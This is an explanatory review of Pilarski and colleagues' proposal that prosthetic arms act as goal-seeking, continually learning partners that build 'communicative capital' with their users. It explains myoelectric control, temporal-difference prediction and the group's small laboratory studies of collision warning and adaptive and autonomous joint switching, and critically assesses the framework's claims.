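# Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents: Pilarski and Colleagues on Prostheses That Learn with Their Users

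## What problem does a robotic arm pose for its user, and what did the 2017 paper propose?

Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, argued that engineers should treat a robotic arm as an agent, a system that pursues goals, rather than as a tool that its wearer operates. The user and device (the paper's "director" and "assistant") would then be partners. Communicative capital is the paper's term for the signals, habits and predictions that such partners build up through use. Pilarski and colleagues expected the pair to achieve more together if the device had more agency.

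A modern prosthetic arm can make far more movements than its wearer can command, and the 2017 proposal grew out of this difficulty. Researchers have worked on controlling powered arms for over fifty years, yet Sherstan, one of the paper's six authors, still called control an open problem in a 2015 master's thesis, *Towards Prosthetic Arms as Wearable Intelligent Robots*. The thesis attributed the problem to this mismatch between functions and control signals.

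### How a myoelectric arm works

Users usually command a powered arm through myoelectric control, which uses the electrical activity of their remaining muscles. A contracting muscle slightly changes the electrical potential at the skin above it. Metal electrodes inside the socket, the rigid shell that fits over the residual limb, measure the change. Pilarski and Hebert (2017), in *Upper and Lower Limb Robotic Prostheses*, describe a setup for someone who has lost an arm above the elbow, with one pair of electrodes over the biceps and another over the triceps. The controller smooths the two signals and uses them to move a single joint, so that tensing one muscle might close the hand and tensing the other might open it. Once a signal passes a threshold, a stronger contraction drives the motor faster.

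The more of an arm someone has lost, the more joints the prosthesis has to supply and the fewer muscles remain to control them. Two muscles are enough for a hand that only opens and closes, but a person with an above-elbow amputation also needs an elbow and a wrist, and may have only one or two places on the limb that give a clean signal.

The common solution is switching. The two muscles control one joint at a time, and the user moves on to the next joint by tensing both muscles at once (a co-contraction), pressing a button or pulling a cable. The joints come up in a fixed order, so the user may have to pass through several to reach the one they want.

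*Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (Edwards, 2016), the master's thesis of another of the six authors, uses the example of drinking a cup of coffee. The user switches to the hand, opens it, moves it around the cup and closes it. The user then switches to the elbow, bends it to bring the cup to the mouth and straightens it to put the cup back, then switches to the hand again and opens it to let go. The user changes joints only three times, but each change can take several signals when the joints are in a fixed list. The Bento Arm, a research arm that the Alberta group uses, has five joints. *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions of a Myoelectric Arm* (Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski, 2016) lists them as shoulder, elbow, wrist rotation, wrist flexion and gripper. If the user steps through them in that order, starting at the elbow, it takes three signals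 to reach the gripper, two more to come round to the elbow and another three to get back to the gripper. One sip therefore requires eight co-contractions or button presses that don't move the arm.

*A Framework and Call to Action for the Future Development of EMG-Based Input in HCI* (2023), a paper on muscle signals as computer input, helps people who have never worn a prosthesis picture the problem by comparing it to using a cursor that requires a co-contraction for every switch between horizontal and vertical movement. Clinicians often respond by reducing the number of functions the wearer can select. Some commercial arms offer more than twenty grips and joint motions, but the wearer may end up with only a handful, chosen to suit the tasks the clinic expects.

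Even less information passes from the device to the user. Users learn to infer a good deal from the arm's movement, the sound of its motors and the vibration they feel through the socket. But most commercial arms do not relay touch or temperature, so users have to watch the hand even during simple tasks. This has changed little since 2017. A doctoral thesis by a third member of the group, *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024), found that feedback of any kind was still not widely available in commercial prostheses.

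How much all this matters to users is less certain than the literature sometimes implies. Pilarski and Hebert cite studies in which 25 to 50 percent of people rejected their electrically powered arms. The usual reasons include poor control and missing sensation, but also weight, discomfort, breakdowns and cost, none of which a better controller would fix. In an older study of injured workers, 83 percent accepted such arms. The rejection figures date from 2007 or earlier, before the newer multi-grip hands and pattern recognition came into clinical use.

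### What pattern recognition changes

Pattern recognition, a form of myoelectric control, was the main remedy on the market when the 2017 paper appeared, though it was still recent. Pilarski and Hebert could name only one commercial system, Coapt's Complete Control. Pattern recognition uses a larger set of electrodes around the limb and analyzes the whole pattern of activity, including its timing and frequencies, whereas conventional control measures the strength of one or two signals. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, then assigns each pattern to a movement. The number of possible commands therefore depends on how many different patterns the user can produce rather than on the number of electrode sites. In theory this removes the limit on commands, but in practice the user's muscles still impose one.

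The classifier has to learn those patterns from the person who will use it. Dawson, Parker and colleagues (2022) describe how in *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships Between Humans and Upper Limb Prostheses*. The user presses a button on the prosthesis or starts the training from a phone. The arm, or a picture of it, runs through its movements one joint at a time, and the user tenses the muscles in whatever way feels right for each. The software stores these contractions as labelled examples and computes the classifier from them, which takes a minute or two. Electrodes shift and muscle signals change from day to day, so the user may have to repeat the training.

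The user has to find contractions that differ clearly from one another and reproduce them, which is harder than pressing the button. People get better at this with practice, and Pilarski and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the user knowing that the device is learning from the demonstration. This observation contains much of their argument, because a user who adjusts a signal to help a machine learn is no longer treating the machine quite like a simple tool such as a hammer.

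*Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version of the 2017 paper, cites randomised trials in which pattern recognition outperformed conventional control on standardised tasks. In the coffee cup example, pattern recognition would at best remove the eight switching signals, so that the user makes the contraction for "bend the elbow" and the elbow bends. But in clinical systems the joints typically still move one after another, whereas a natural arm would bend and turn at the same time. The classifier also does not change between training sessions, and it has no record of what the user usually does after grasping a cup.

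Research systems have since gone further. In *Online Adaptation for Myographic Control of Natural Dexterous Hand and Finger Movements*, Betthauser, Greene and Dhawan (2024) decoded seven finger and wrist movements simultaneously from muscle signals at the skin, with lower error than traditional methods and almost no delay. Participants moved as they liked while the models adapted, instead of following a scripted training session. However, all nine participants had intact arms, including the muscles that an amputation removes or damages. The study shows that surface signals can carry enough information to decode these movements, but not how much of that information remains in a residual limb.

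### Reward, value and prediction

A pattern-recognition classifier learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind the 2017 proposal, an agent instead acts, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. By trial and error, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time. For a prosthesis, the reward could be the user's approval, sent through a dedicated channel.

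Reward often comes late, so the agent also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation. If the user wants to drink, an open hand next to a cup has a higher value than a closed one, although neither has earned any reward yet.

A value function predicts reward, and the method used to learn it can also learn to predict other signals. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski had the Bento Arm predict how much each of its five joints would move over roughly the next half second. They used temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction at every time step by comparing it with the next observation and the next prediction. For example, if the arm predicts that the elbow will stay still, but the elbow starts to bend a twentieth of a second later, the method raises its earlier estimate for that situation without waiting for the movement to finish.

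This suits a prosthesis rather well. The arm produces a constant stream of joint positions, motor loads and muscle signals, and the user's next movement always shows whether a prediction was right, so nobody has to label the data. Edwards, Kearney and colleagues made this case early on in *Temporal-Difference Learning to Assist Human Decision Making* (2013), arguing that the user confirms a prediction by accepting the joint the device suggests and corrects it by picking another. With these predictions, the device can offer the most likely joint first, a method the group named adaptive switching.

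Under the 2017 paper's definitions, an arm that only learns to predict is an adapting mechanism. It has a goal only if it also tries to improve some measure of its own situation, such as the reward it receives. Most of the prosthetic experiments the authors discuss involve devices that only predict. The authors recommend a goal-seeking prosthesis, although they acknowledge that researchers had explored goal-seeking in prostheses much less.

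### Two laboratories in Edmonton

All six authors worked at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. Patrick Pilarski, Kory Mathewson, Craig Sherstan, Adam Parker and Ann Edwards belonged to both the Division of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation, in the medical faculty, and the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in computing science. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who wrote its standard textbook with Andrew Barto, belonged only to the laboratory. The two fields had mixed so thoroughly that Sherstan wrote his computing science thesis about prosthetic arms and Edwards wrote her rehabilitation science thesis about reinforcement learning.

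The rehabilitation researchers had robotic arms, a link to the nearby Glenrose Rehabilitation Hospital, and a control problem that was getting worse as manufacturers added joints. Sutton's laboratory had algorithms that learn predictions in real time from streams of sensor data. A robot strapped to a person is a demanding test for such algorithms because the person keeps changing too. The 2013 paper already combined the two, with a co-author from the hospital and money from the hospital's foundation. By 2017 the funders also included Google DeepMind.

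### From workshop paper to journal article

The idea of communicative capital took seven years to reach a journal. Pilarski, Sutton and Mathewson (2015) introduced it in *Prosthetic Devices as Goal-Seeking Agents*, a paper for a workshop on non-invasive interfaces between machines and the peripheral nervous system, although the title emphasized goals. Pilarski and Sutton (2016) made the idea the focus of an April talk, *Building Communicative Capital during Human-Machine Collaboration*, and explained the term by setting dictionary entries for "communicative" and "capital" side by side and joining them.

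Pilarski and his colleagues finished a first draft of the long paper on 23 July 2016. The best-known version is dated 9 November 2017, runs to about 12,000 words and is labelled an unpublished technical report undergoing peer review. The journal *Neural Computing and Applications* received a shorter version in February 2022, accepted it in October and put it online on 14 November. Mathewson was now first author and Pilarski last. Mathewson had moved to DeepMind in Montreal and Sherstan to Sony AI in Tokyo. Parker, then a doctoral student, had conceived the new figures and written the section on guide dogs.

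Mathewson and colleagues call their article a perspective, and the term also fits the 2017 report, since neither contains a new experiment. The 2017 report reinterprets data from earlier studies, many of them by the same group. Edwards had counted how often people had to switch joints by hand, and Parker had measured how hard a robot arm pressed against the walls of its workspace. Pilarski and colleagues read both results as signs that user and device can do more together when the device has more agency. They wrote that this hypothesis still needed rigorous testing, and the first question they listed was how to measure agency.

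## What is communicative capital, and does the argument for it hold?

Pilarski and colleagues defined agency as the degree to which an autonomous system can have, seek and achieve goals, though they did not know how to measure it. They saw this as close to a definition in the Belmont Report, a 1979 US document on the ethics of research with human subjects. That definition requires the ability to deliberate about personal goals and act on that deliberation, which is a lot to require of a prosthesis. To apply the idea anyway, they broke agency down into five attributes, any of which a user or a device may have.

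| Attribute | Meaning | Prosthetic example |
|---|---|---|
| Being a mechanism | Responds to signals in a fixed way | A conventional myoelectric controller that turns a stronger contraction into a faster motor |
| Adapting | Changes its responses lastingly through experience | A pattern-recognition classifier during training, or adaptive switching during use |
| Having a goal | Tries to improve some measure of its own situation | The user of any prosthesis, or a device that learns from reward |
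| Modelling the partner as adapting | Expects the partner to learn, and signals accordingly | A user who makes clear, distinct contractions because the classifier is learning from them |
| Modelling the partner as having a goal | Expects the partner to have aims, and signals accordingly | A user who trains an arm through approval, knowing that the arm learns to earn more of it |

In their 2016 talk, Pilarski and Sutton drew the attributes as two ladders, one for each partner, with five numbered rungs each. By 2017 the group let the attributes occur in any combination and said that the list was incomplete. A single change can add an attribute to both partners. If engineers make a device adaptive, its user can begin to model it as adapting, and both partners then count as having more agency.

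The list of attributes fits the definition awkwardly. A fixed controller has no goals, so by definition it should have no agency, yet the diagrams show it with some. The last two attributes depend on what one partner believes about the other, even if the belief is false. A user who wrongly thinks that a fixed controller is learning would therefore count as having more agency than a user who knows it is fixed.

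### From agency to capacity

Capacity is how well a user and device perform together on some measure, such as the time they take to finish a task. Their maximum capacity is the best performance they could reach together, and their realized capacity is their current performance. The maximum is hard to observe, so Pilarski and colleagues suggested approximating it from a reference group's performance.

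A capacity function links agency to maximum capacity. To use it, one adds up the user's attributes and the device's attributes, combines the two totals and reads the maximum off a curve. Each measure has its own curve. For a conventional arm, the authors sketched curves for everyday tasks, the attention the arm requires, and embodiment, the feeling that the arm is part of one's body. A wearer may learn new tasks quickly but need far longer to stop watching the hand. The curves have no units, and the authors acknowledged that a designer may not know their true shape.

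### What user and device build up

Communicative capital lets a user and device approach their maximum as a pair. Pilarski and Sutton called it "an asset of shared understanding" in 2016. The 2017 paper defines it as a set of communication resources, something like a language, that user and device build up through ongoing interaction. These include a wearer's feel for the sound and vibration of the motors, the muscle contractions that stand for movements in pattern recognition, and the device's predictions in adaptive switching.

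Communicative capital takes effort to build and maintain. Users do some of this work during ordinary use and some in dedicated sessions, such as training in the clinic before they take the arm home. Pilarski and colleagues compared these sessions to stopping a conversation to define a term, which takes time now but saves time later. Users may also need to make an ongoing effort, for example by keeping their signals clearer than would otherwise be necessary.

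At least one partner has to be able to adapt, since otherwise neither would retain anything from the interaction. With a conventional arm, only the user learns. The authors were inconsistent about this, though. When they discussed clinical tests, they counted a fixed controller's built-in mapping from muscle signals to motors as its communicative capital, even though that mapping came from the designers and not from interaction with the user.

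Pilarski and colleagues also described communicative capital as compression and decompression. The sender uses a short signal to stand for a larger set of associations and intentions, which the receiver then tries to recover. If two people reach for the same object and one hesitates, the other may take the hesitation as a signal to go ahead. This matters for an arm with only two usable muscle sites, because each signal can mean more even though the channel stays narrow. Suppose a device has learned that its wearer always opens the hand after lowering a cup to the table. One switching signal at that moment could select the hand and prepare it to open. But the receiver may also recover only part of the meaning, get it wrong or add something the sender never intended. The device might then open the hand too early and drop the cup.

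Mathewson and colleagues gave a more detailed definition in 2022. Communicative capital could now consist of knowledge, conventions, beliefs, models and predictions about the other partner, which both partners store in their own memories. They also defined it as eventually letting the partners perform tasks at a capacity "greater than either individual could achieve alone".

The list of contents is an improvement, because researchers can look for a stored prediction more easily than for a "communication resource". The other two changes create problems. A conventional arm has no memory of its wearer, so the wearer's skill with it would count as capital under the 2017 version but arguably not the 2022 one, even though both require only one partner to adapt. If a shared habit counts as capital only when it improves performance, the claim that capital improves performance becomes true by definition,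 and no experiment can test it.

### From approval to shorthand

Pilarski and colleagues imagined four steps by which a user and a goal-seeking device could build capital from nothing:

1. The user can only send reward, to show approval or disapproval. No other signal has an agreed meaning yet.
2. The device learns a value function that connects the user's face, body language and tone of voice with the reward to come. Training becomes less tedious, because the user no longer has to reward the device so consistently.
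3. With the help of these learned values, the user teaches simple commands, such as pointing or a cue for changing joints.
4. User and device build on the simple commands to establish higher-level ones and shorthand. For the cup of coffee, this might be a single cue for reaching, grasping and lifting.

The steps show why the authors wanted the device to have a goal. Reward has a fixed meaning from the start, and other signals can get their meaning from it. A device that only predicts can learn what the user tends to do next, but it has no signal for whether the user liked the result.

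This is all a thought experiment, which Mathewson and colleagues labelled hypothetical. In their version, the user begins with positive feedback only, teaches a "convention" (the earlier text said "a language"), and at the third step starts to model how his or her own behaviour affects the device's learning. The second step seems the most fragile, because a wearer's face can reflect much besides the arm's last movement, such as discomfort from a sore socket.

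### The guide dog

The authors' main example of such a working partnership is a person with a guide dog. Volunteers raise the puppies and teach them basic obedience, taking care not to overtrain them, and professional instructors finish the training. The dog learns to lead and to tug slightly on walks, which most owners train out of a pet. It also has to refuse a command when it perceives danger, and Pilarski and colleagues note that trainers consider an overly obedient dog a failure. The future owner must also learn the dog's vocabulary and what to expect from it. The instructor has communicative capital with both and uses it to help them build capital with each other. Clinical staff could do something similar for a prosthesis and its wearer.

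Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, set out what a machine would need to do to refuse commands as a guide dog does. It has to hold a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe, interpret the goal of the immediate command, and infer the plan behind it. Then it has to check the plan against both goals. If they conflict, it has to choose a response, and it might ask a question or choose a different plan before refusing. For example, a prosthetic hand might receive the signal to open while it holds a full cup. It should open if the cup is over a table, but probably not if the cup is over the wearer's lap. A pattern-recognition controller that receives only muscle signals cannot distinguish these situations.

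The dog's disobedience is useful because the dog can see the approaching car and its owner cannot. Parker writes that guide dogs take responsibility where they have different information from the human. A sighted person usually knows more about the scene than a prosthetic arm does. The arm may have better information about its motor temperature, battery charge and grip force, so the case for letting it disobey would have to start with those. Refusal is harder in a changing scene, even with better information. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a follower prevents harm even when no safe path to the goal exists, but the model assumes fixed surroundings, which a guide dog can't count on.

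### Whose goals the device pursues

Pilarski and colleagues also used motor temperature and battery charge as examples of goals that a device might have of its own. They expected a goal-seeking prosthesis to work mainly for the user's approval, like an assistant in a company, but it might start out trying to keep its motors from overheating and its battery from running down. The user's directions could override these aims, and the device would gradually align its behaviour with the user's goals as those goals became clear.

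The authors thought this could happen during normal use, much as it does between people who work together. They also expected communication to regulate itself, since a receiver can ignore signals that don't further its goals, and a sender has no reason to keep sending signals that don't benefit it.

Approval is an imperfect measure of what a user wants. People approve late, forget to approve, or approve of a movement, such as a grip that wears out the motor, because they cannot see the harm it does. The goals can also conflict. If the motor overheats while the wearer is holding a handrail on the stairs, protecting the motor could cause a fall, and the wearer may have no time to override the prosthesis.

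Relying on approval also conflicts with the guide dog comparison. A device that works for its user's approval has an incentive to obey, because a refusal tends to annoy the user at the time. A guide dog refuses because an instructor trained it to do so before it met its owner. Similarly, a prosthesis would probably need a safety goal from someone other than its user. Mathewson and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in 2022, when they called mechanisms for aligning human and machine goals critical and left them to future work.

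### Testing the argument

The case for goal-seeking prostheses rests on four claims:

1. A prosthesis can have goals, and it is useful to treat it as an agent that has them.
2. The agency of user and device adds up, so a device with more agency gives the pair more agency.
3. A pair with more agency has a higher maximum capacity, and this exceeds the sum of what the partners could reach separately.
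4. Communicative capital lets the pair realize this capacity, and partners with more agency have better opportunities to build it.

Whether a prosthesis has goals depends on its controller. Dawson and colleagues compared three controllers using criteria from research on joint action, the study of how people coordinate to change something around them. They concluded that a fixed controller represents no goal, but could not decide about pattern recognition or adaptive switching. A pattern recognition controller might represent a goal such as moving the hand to a certain position. Adaptive switching also receives joint positions and gripper load, which could help it locate objects. Neither is likely to represent a goal such as folding a towel. They thought a device that learns from an external reward would qualify as having a goal, so the claim that prostheses have goals is reasonable for reward-driven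 ones.

Adding up agency is harder to defend. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued that any measurement of agency depends on prior choices, including where to draw the boundary around the agent and which changes count as adaptation. For example, an observer could reasonably count a stick as part of the person wielding it or leave it out. The same is true of a prosthetic arm. The 2017 scheme treats embodiment as a form of success, but the more an arm feels like part of its wearer, the less clear it is that there are two agents to add up.

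*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this view because the view makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. It instead reserves agency for systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing, which would presumably exclude a fixed controller. Neither account provides a common unit for measuring agency in a person and a machine. Pilarski and colleagues asked whether agency varies smoothly or comes in blocks "without concrete measure". If it comes in blocks, researchers can still compare a device with and without one attribute, but they can't add the device's agency to the user's.

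The claim that the pair's capacity exceeds the sum of the separate capacities depends on the shape of the curve relating agency to capacity, and Pilarski and colleagues based it on what they called an arbitrary curve. Suppose the user's agency is 3 and the device's is 2 (illustrative numbers that appear in neither paper). If capacity is the square of agency, the pair reaches 5² = 25, while the separate capacities add up to 9 + 4 = 13. If capacity is the square root of agency, the pair reaches √5 ≈ 2.24, while the sum is √3 + √2 ≈ 3.15. More agency brings more capacity in both cases, but the pair exceeds the sum only on the curve that gets steeper. Many prosthetic measures have to flatten out eventually, since nobody can complete more than 100 percent of the tasks in a test.

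Mathewson and colleagues relied mainly on the weaker claim that the pair can do more than either partner alone, which both curves satisfy, since 2.24 is more than √3 ≈ 1.73. They kept the stronger claim as a possibility for partners who model each other and know how to use each other's abilities. They also said that a pair can fall short of the sum if the partners interfere with each other. This is sensible, but the scheme cannot represent interference, because on a rising curve more agency never makes a pair worse. If partners can interfere with each other, capacity also depends on how well they work together.

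Research on other partnerships shows that both outcomes occur. In *What's in a Friendship?*, Brennan and Enns (2015) had 36 pairs of students search cluttered pictures for target objects, alone and together. The pairs did better than a model of the best the same two people could do working independently. Friends collaborated more efficiently than non-friends, but only when they could see each other. Parker cites this result to support treating prostheses as partners. But the researchers had a baseline because each student could do the task alone, whereas a prosthetic arm can't do a task such as drinking coffee by itself. *Collaborative Wayfinding*, a review of how groups find their way, describes the opposite effect, collaborative inhibition, in which a group remembers less effectively than its members do alone.

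The evidence on people working with AI is less encouraging for the stronger claim. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the pair outperforms the human alone, from synergy, where it outperforms both the human and the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The combinations beat humans alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combinations did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations that divided the labour tended to do better, which may favour prostheses, since user and arm always have different jobs. Augmentation is the more relevant test for a prosthesis, and the useful comparison is with the same user wearing a less capable arm.

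Pilarski and colleagues' strongest claim is that goal-seeking in the device, matched by a user who models the device as goal-seeking, "strictly increases" maximum capacity. They reasoned that reward opens a new channel of communication. But a new channel need not raise the pair's best possible performance, though it should not lower it, since the pair can leave the channel unused. Even this weaker claim assumes that an unused channel takes up none of the user's limited attention, which is doubtful. Two of the authors had already found that training an arm by reward could add to the user's mental effort. In 2022 Mathewson and colleagues dropped "strictly" but still wrote that goal-seeking increases maximum capacity.

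An experiment can't easily confirm even that, because it measures only realized capacity. If someone moves 10 blocks a minute with a fixed arm and 14 with an adaptive one, the adaptive arm may have raised the maximum from 12 to 16. Or the maximum may be 16 with both arms, and the adaptive arm only helped the user get closer to it. Pilarski and colleagues interpret improvements with adaptive switching as increases in both maximum and realized capacity.

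Communicative capital raises a similar problem as long as researchers infer it from better performance and then use it to explain that performance. Pilarski and colleagues asked in 2017 whether anyone needs to identify specific capital, or whether the idea is useful "primarily as a conceptual tool". Mathewson and colleagues later suggested a partial answer. Measures of where people look and how they move while using a prosthesis can indicate how well they predict its behaviour, which may offer a way to quantify the user's capital. Researchers can inspect the device's learned predictions directly. Without such measurements, researchers can use the concept to ask what each partner has learned about the other, but not to predict how much better a particular pair will perform.

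## Why should a prosthesis keep learning during use, and what evidence did the authors have?

A pattern-recognition classifier stays fixed between training sessions. Pilarski and colleagues wanted a prosthesis to keep learning during everyday use, which researchers call continual learning.

The main argument for learning during use is that conditions change after a training session. Muscles tire, and the same intention can produce a different signal when the user lifts the arm or carries something heavy. Tasks change too, and a joint order that suits putting away dishes may be a nuisance at a desk. Users also get better at controlling the arm, and no two start out alike.

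Designers can anticipate some of this, such as by training a classifier with the arm in several positions to make it less sensitive to position. Edwards acknowledged that, for a simple task, an engineer could write a different joint order by hand for each part of the workspace. But nobody can do this for every room and task in a wearer's life. Edwards instead proposed an arm that starts with no information about the user or the task and learns regularities during use, which would also spare clinical staff some recalibration.

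In his 2022 talk *Limbs that Keep Learning*, Pilarski said he thought nearly everyone in the field would agree that prostheses should adapt to the individual, but he expected disagreement over whether they should keep adapting after they leave the clinic. He also wanted a continual learner to do more than update constantly. It should adjust quickly to changes while retaining what it learned before, and these two requirements are in tension.

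### The authors' own worries

An advantage of a device that never changes is that its user only has to learn it once. Someone who knows that the gripper is three signals away can send three signals without looking. If the device reorders its joints, that habit no longer works.

When the wearer and the prosthesis both learn, each adjusts to behaviour that the other is still changing. Pilarski and colleagues wrote that experiments would have to look for "maladaptation, oscillation, or divergence". Suppose a wearer starts pausing to check which joint the arm will offer. If the arm treats the pause as a new pattern and changes its offer, the wearer has even more reason to pause.

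Mathewson and colleagues expanded on the risks in 2022. A learning algorithm on a robot attached to someone's body has to be safe under a wide range of conditions, and researchers had not yet shown this. People also tend to expect machines to stay the same, so keeping track of a changing one adds mental effort to the task. Slowing the learning down would not necessarily help, because users may lose interest in a device that doesn't seem to learn.

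### How the device learns a prediction

The evidence available in 2017 came from small laboratory studies the group had published between 2011 and 2016. In the studies of switching, shared control and reward, the devices learned while people used them. In the predictive feedback experiment, the device learned only during a training session, but it gives the simplest illustration of temporal-difference learning.

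Parker, Edwards and Pilarski had a robot arm predict the electrical load on its shoulder motor so that the arm could warn the person steering it. This load jumps when the arm hits something. The 2017 paper cites their preliminary findings, which they reported in 2014. They published the full paper in 2019, and it became the fourth chapter of Parker's thesis.

Every 50 milliseconds, the software records which of 32 position ranges the shoulder is in, and whether it is moving clockwise, moving counterclockwise or standing still. This makes 96 possible situations, and the software stores a number, called a weight, for each. The prediction is the weight for the current situation plus a baseline weight that always counts. After each step, the software corrects its weights:

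wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α(τₜ₊₁ + γwₜᵀxₜ₊₁ − wₜᵀxₜ)xₜ

Here w is the list of weights, x represents the current situation, and wᵀx is the prediction for that situation. τₜ₊₁ is the motor's next load reading. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old prediction and a better estimate that uses one more observation. The step size α, set to 0.1, determines how much of that gap each update corrects.

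The device predicts a weighted sum of future loads. The next load has a weight of 1, and each later load has 0.92 times the weight of the one before it, because the discount γ was 0.92. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5, so the prediction covers roughly 12 steps of 50 milliseconds, or about 0.6 seconds. The cutoff is gradual, so a load 12 steps after the next one still has a weight of 0.92¹² ≈ 0.37.

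Suppose the arm is moving towards a wall (the numbers are illustrative and leave out the baseline weight). The prediction is 200 for its current situation and 500 for the next one, and the motor load is 100 as the arm moves between them. The better estimate is 100 + 0.92 × 500 = 560, so the error is 560 − 200 = 360. The update adds 0.1 × 360 = 36, raising the prediction from 200 to 236. The arm has learned this without touching the wall on this pass, by using its own prediction for the next position. Over repeated passes, the predictions also rise at positions farther from the wall, so the warning comes earlier.

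### Warning the user before a collision

Five able-bodied participants steered the arm with a thumb joystick. The arm was wearable, but the researchers fixed it to a mannequin and allowed only the shoulder to move, at constant speed, inside a box 27 centimetres wide. Each participant did four five-minute tasks. In the first, they repeatedly pushed the arm against the two side walls while the software learned. In the other three, they wore a blindfold, listened to music that drowned out the taps, and tried to move the arm from wall to wall, getting close to each without hitting it hard.

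The three blindfolded tasks differed only in their feedback, and one had none. In the reactive task, a small motor on the participant's shoulder vibrated when the load passed 420 on a scale up to 1,024. In the predictive task, it vibrated when the prediction passed 900. The predictive threshold is more sensitive because the prediction adds up 12.5 steps' worth of load, so a steady load of 72 would reach it. Parker explains that noise from ordinary movement would set off a reactive alarm that sensitive, but has little effect on a learned prediction.

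Average load differed between the three conditions (F(2,8) = 16.385, p = 0.001). It was lower with predictive feedback than with reactive feedback (p = 0.038) or no feedback (p = 0.031). Reactive feedback did not reduce load significantly compared with no feedback, perhaps because the arm is already pressing on the wall by the time the user feels the vibration. Parker observed that participants still approached both walls and touched them lightly, so they were not keeping the load down just by avoiding the walls. According to Pilarski and colleagues, participants in the 2014 report also crossed the box more often with predictive feedback.

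Five people is a tiny sample, and some of their improvement may be due to practice. Parker describes the predictive task as the final one and mentions no randomization, so participants had probably already practiced blindfolded for ten minutes when they reached it. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of early warning. A buzzer set to go off at a fixed angle just before each wall might have helped as much, although an engineer would have had to measure where the walls were.

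More importantly for the 2017 argument, the researchers froze the weights after the first task, so the experiment did not test continual learning. A device that keeps learning can forget the walls once its user stops hitting them, a problem that freezing the weights avoided and that Parker took up later. The experiment also did not test two partners who model each other, since participants did not know whether the feedback came from a learning device.

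### Adaptive switching

Using recorded data, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2012) found that a learned joint order could outperform the best fixed one. Edwards and her colleagues then tested adaptive switching with people using a robot arm (2015; also the third chapter of Edwards's thesis). The arm learned during use and began every trial with no prior learning. A synthesized voice named each joint as the user switched to it.

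One participant had an above-elbow amputation and had never used myoelectric control. Another was able-bodied and had some experience with it. In three-minute trials, they repeatedly opened and closed the hand on one side of a table, rotated the arm to the other side, waved the wrist and rotated the arm back. After the first few switches between joints, one signal was usually enough to select the right joint. Adaptive switching saved each of them about 20 seconds per trial, or 11 percent of the time.

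In a harder task, three able-bodied people moved five balls over a divider, five times per trial. One round took at least 75 switches with the fixed order and 35 with an arm that always offered the right joint first. The averages over three trials with each method were as follows.

| Participant | Switches, fixed order | Switches, adaptive | Minutes, fixed order | Minutes, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
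| Experienced user | 463 | 337 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| First novice | 528 | 359 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Second novice | 503 | 369 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The second novice made 134 fewer switches but saved almost no time. Novices hesitated after switching, and one said he paused to check whether the arm had chosen correctly. The experienced user reported more trust in the arm's choices. Even in this small study, then, keeping track of a changing device took time, and for one person that cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. Edwards expected novices to save more time with practice. By the fifth round, all three users were making about half as many switches as with the fixed order, and the experienced user was about 20 percent faster.

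These results show that an arm can learn a useful joint order within minutes, but not that it has to keep learning afterwards, because Edwards compared the learning arm with a fixed list and not with an arm that had learned the task and then stopped learning. The arm also started afresh in each trial, so we can't conclude anything about changes over days or months, which are a large part of the case for continual learning.

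### Autonomous switching

Even with a perfect joint order, the user must send a signal each time they change joints. In *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch* (2016), Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski tried to remove that signal too. Their arm predicts whether the user would accept a switch, and switches by itself when the prediction passes 0.3. If the user then moves the new joint, the arm counts this as acceptance and the prediction rises. If the user switches back, the prediction falls.

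The first experiment is the group's most direct evidence for learning that continues during use. An experienced, able-bodied operator repeatedly opened and closed the gripper at both ends of the shoulder's range. After four visits to each end, about 70 seconds into the task, the arm began switching to the gripper there by itself. The operator then stopped using the gripper on the right. After three corrections, the arm stopped switching to it there but continued to do so on the left. If its predictions had been fixed, the arm would have needed the same correction every time. Still, this was one person doing one simple task with a game controller, which gives much cleaner signals than muscles do.

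A second able-bodied participant used muscle signals and tried four switching methods: a fixed order, adaptive switching, autonomous switching, and autonomous switching with a vibration on the forearm. The vibration grew stronger as the arm became more likely to switch. Without it, the participant was often unsure whether the arm was about to switch and made more errors. In one three-minute trial, the arm made a single autonomous switch without the vibration and 12 with it. Autonomous switching with vibration reduced the number of manual switches, but the time spent switching was about the same as with adaptive switching.

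Edwards's thesis adds three people who moved balls over the divider for ten rounds, once with each method. The results were mixed:

- The first participant made fewer manual switches with autonomous switching, in several rounds fewer than the 35 that perfect adaptive switching would require.
- The second saved no manual switches compared with adaptive switching, and the total number of switches went up.
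- The third often needed fewer than five manual switches per round. With muscle control, this took about as long as adaptive switching, and with a joystick it took longer.

The third participant, the expert, was the experimenter and knew how the algorithm worked. Pilarski and colleagues used Edwards's thesis to argue that expert users realized more capacity than non-experts. Edwards noticed that users who understood the system moved in more repeatable ways, which made them easier to predict. In adaptive switching, they also tended to accept the first joint the system offered, even if they would have chosen another. This is a fair example of communicative capital on the user's side, but it also means that some of the improvement came from users adapting to the arm. Edwards was unsure whether less experienced users would do the same.

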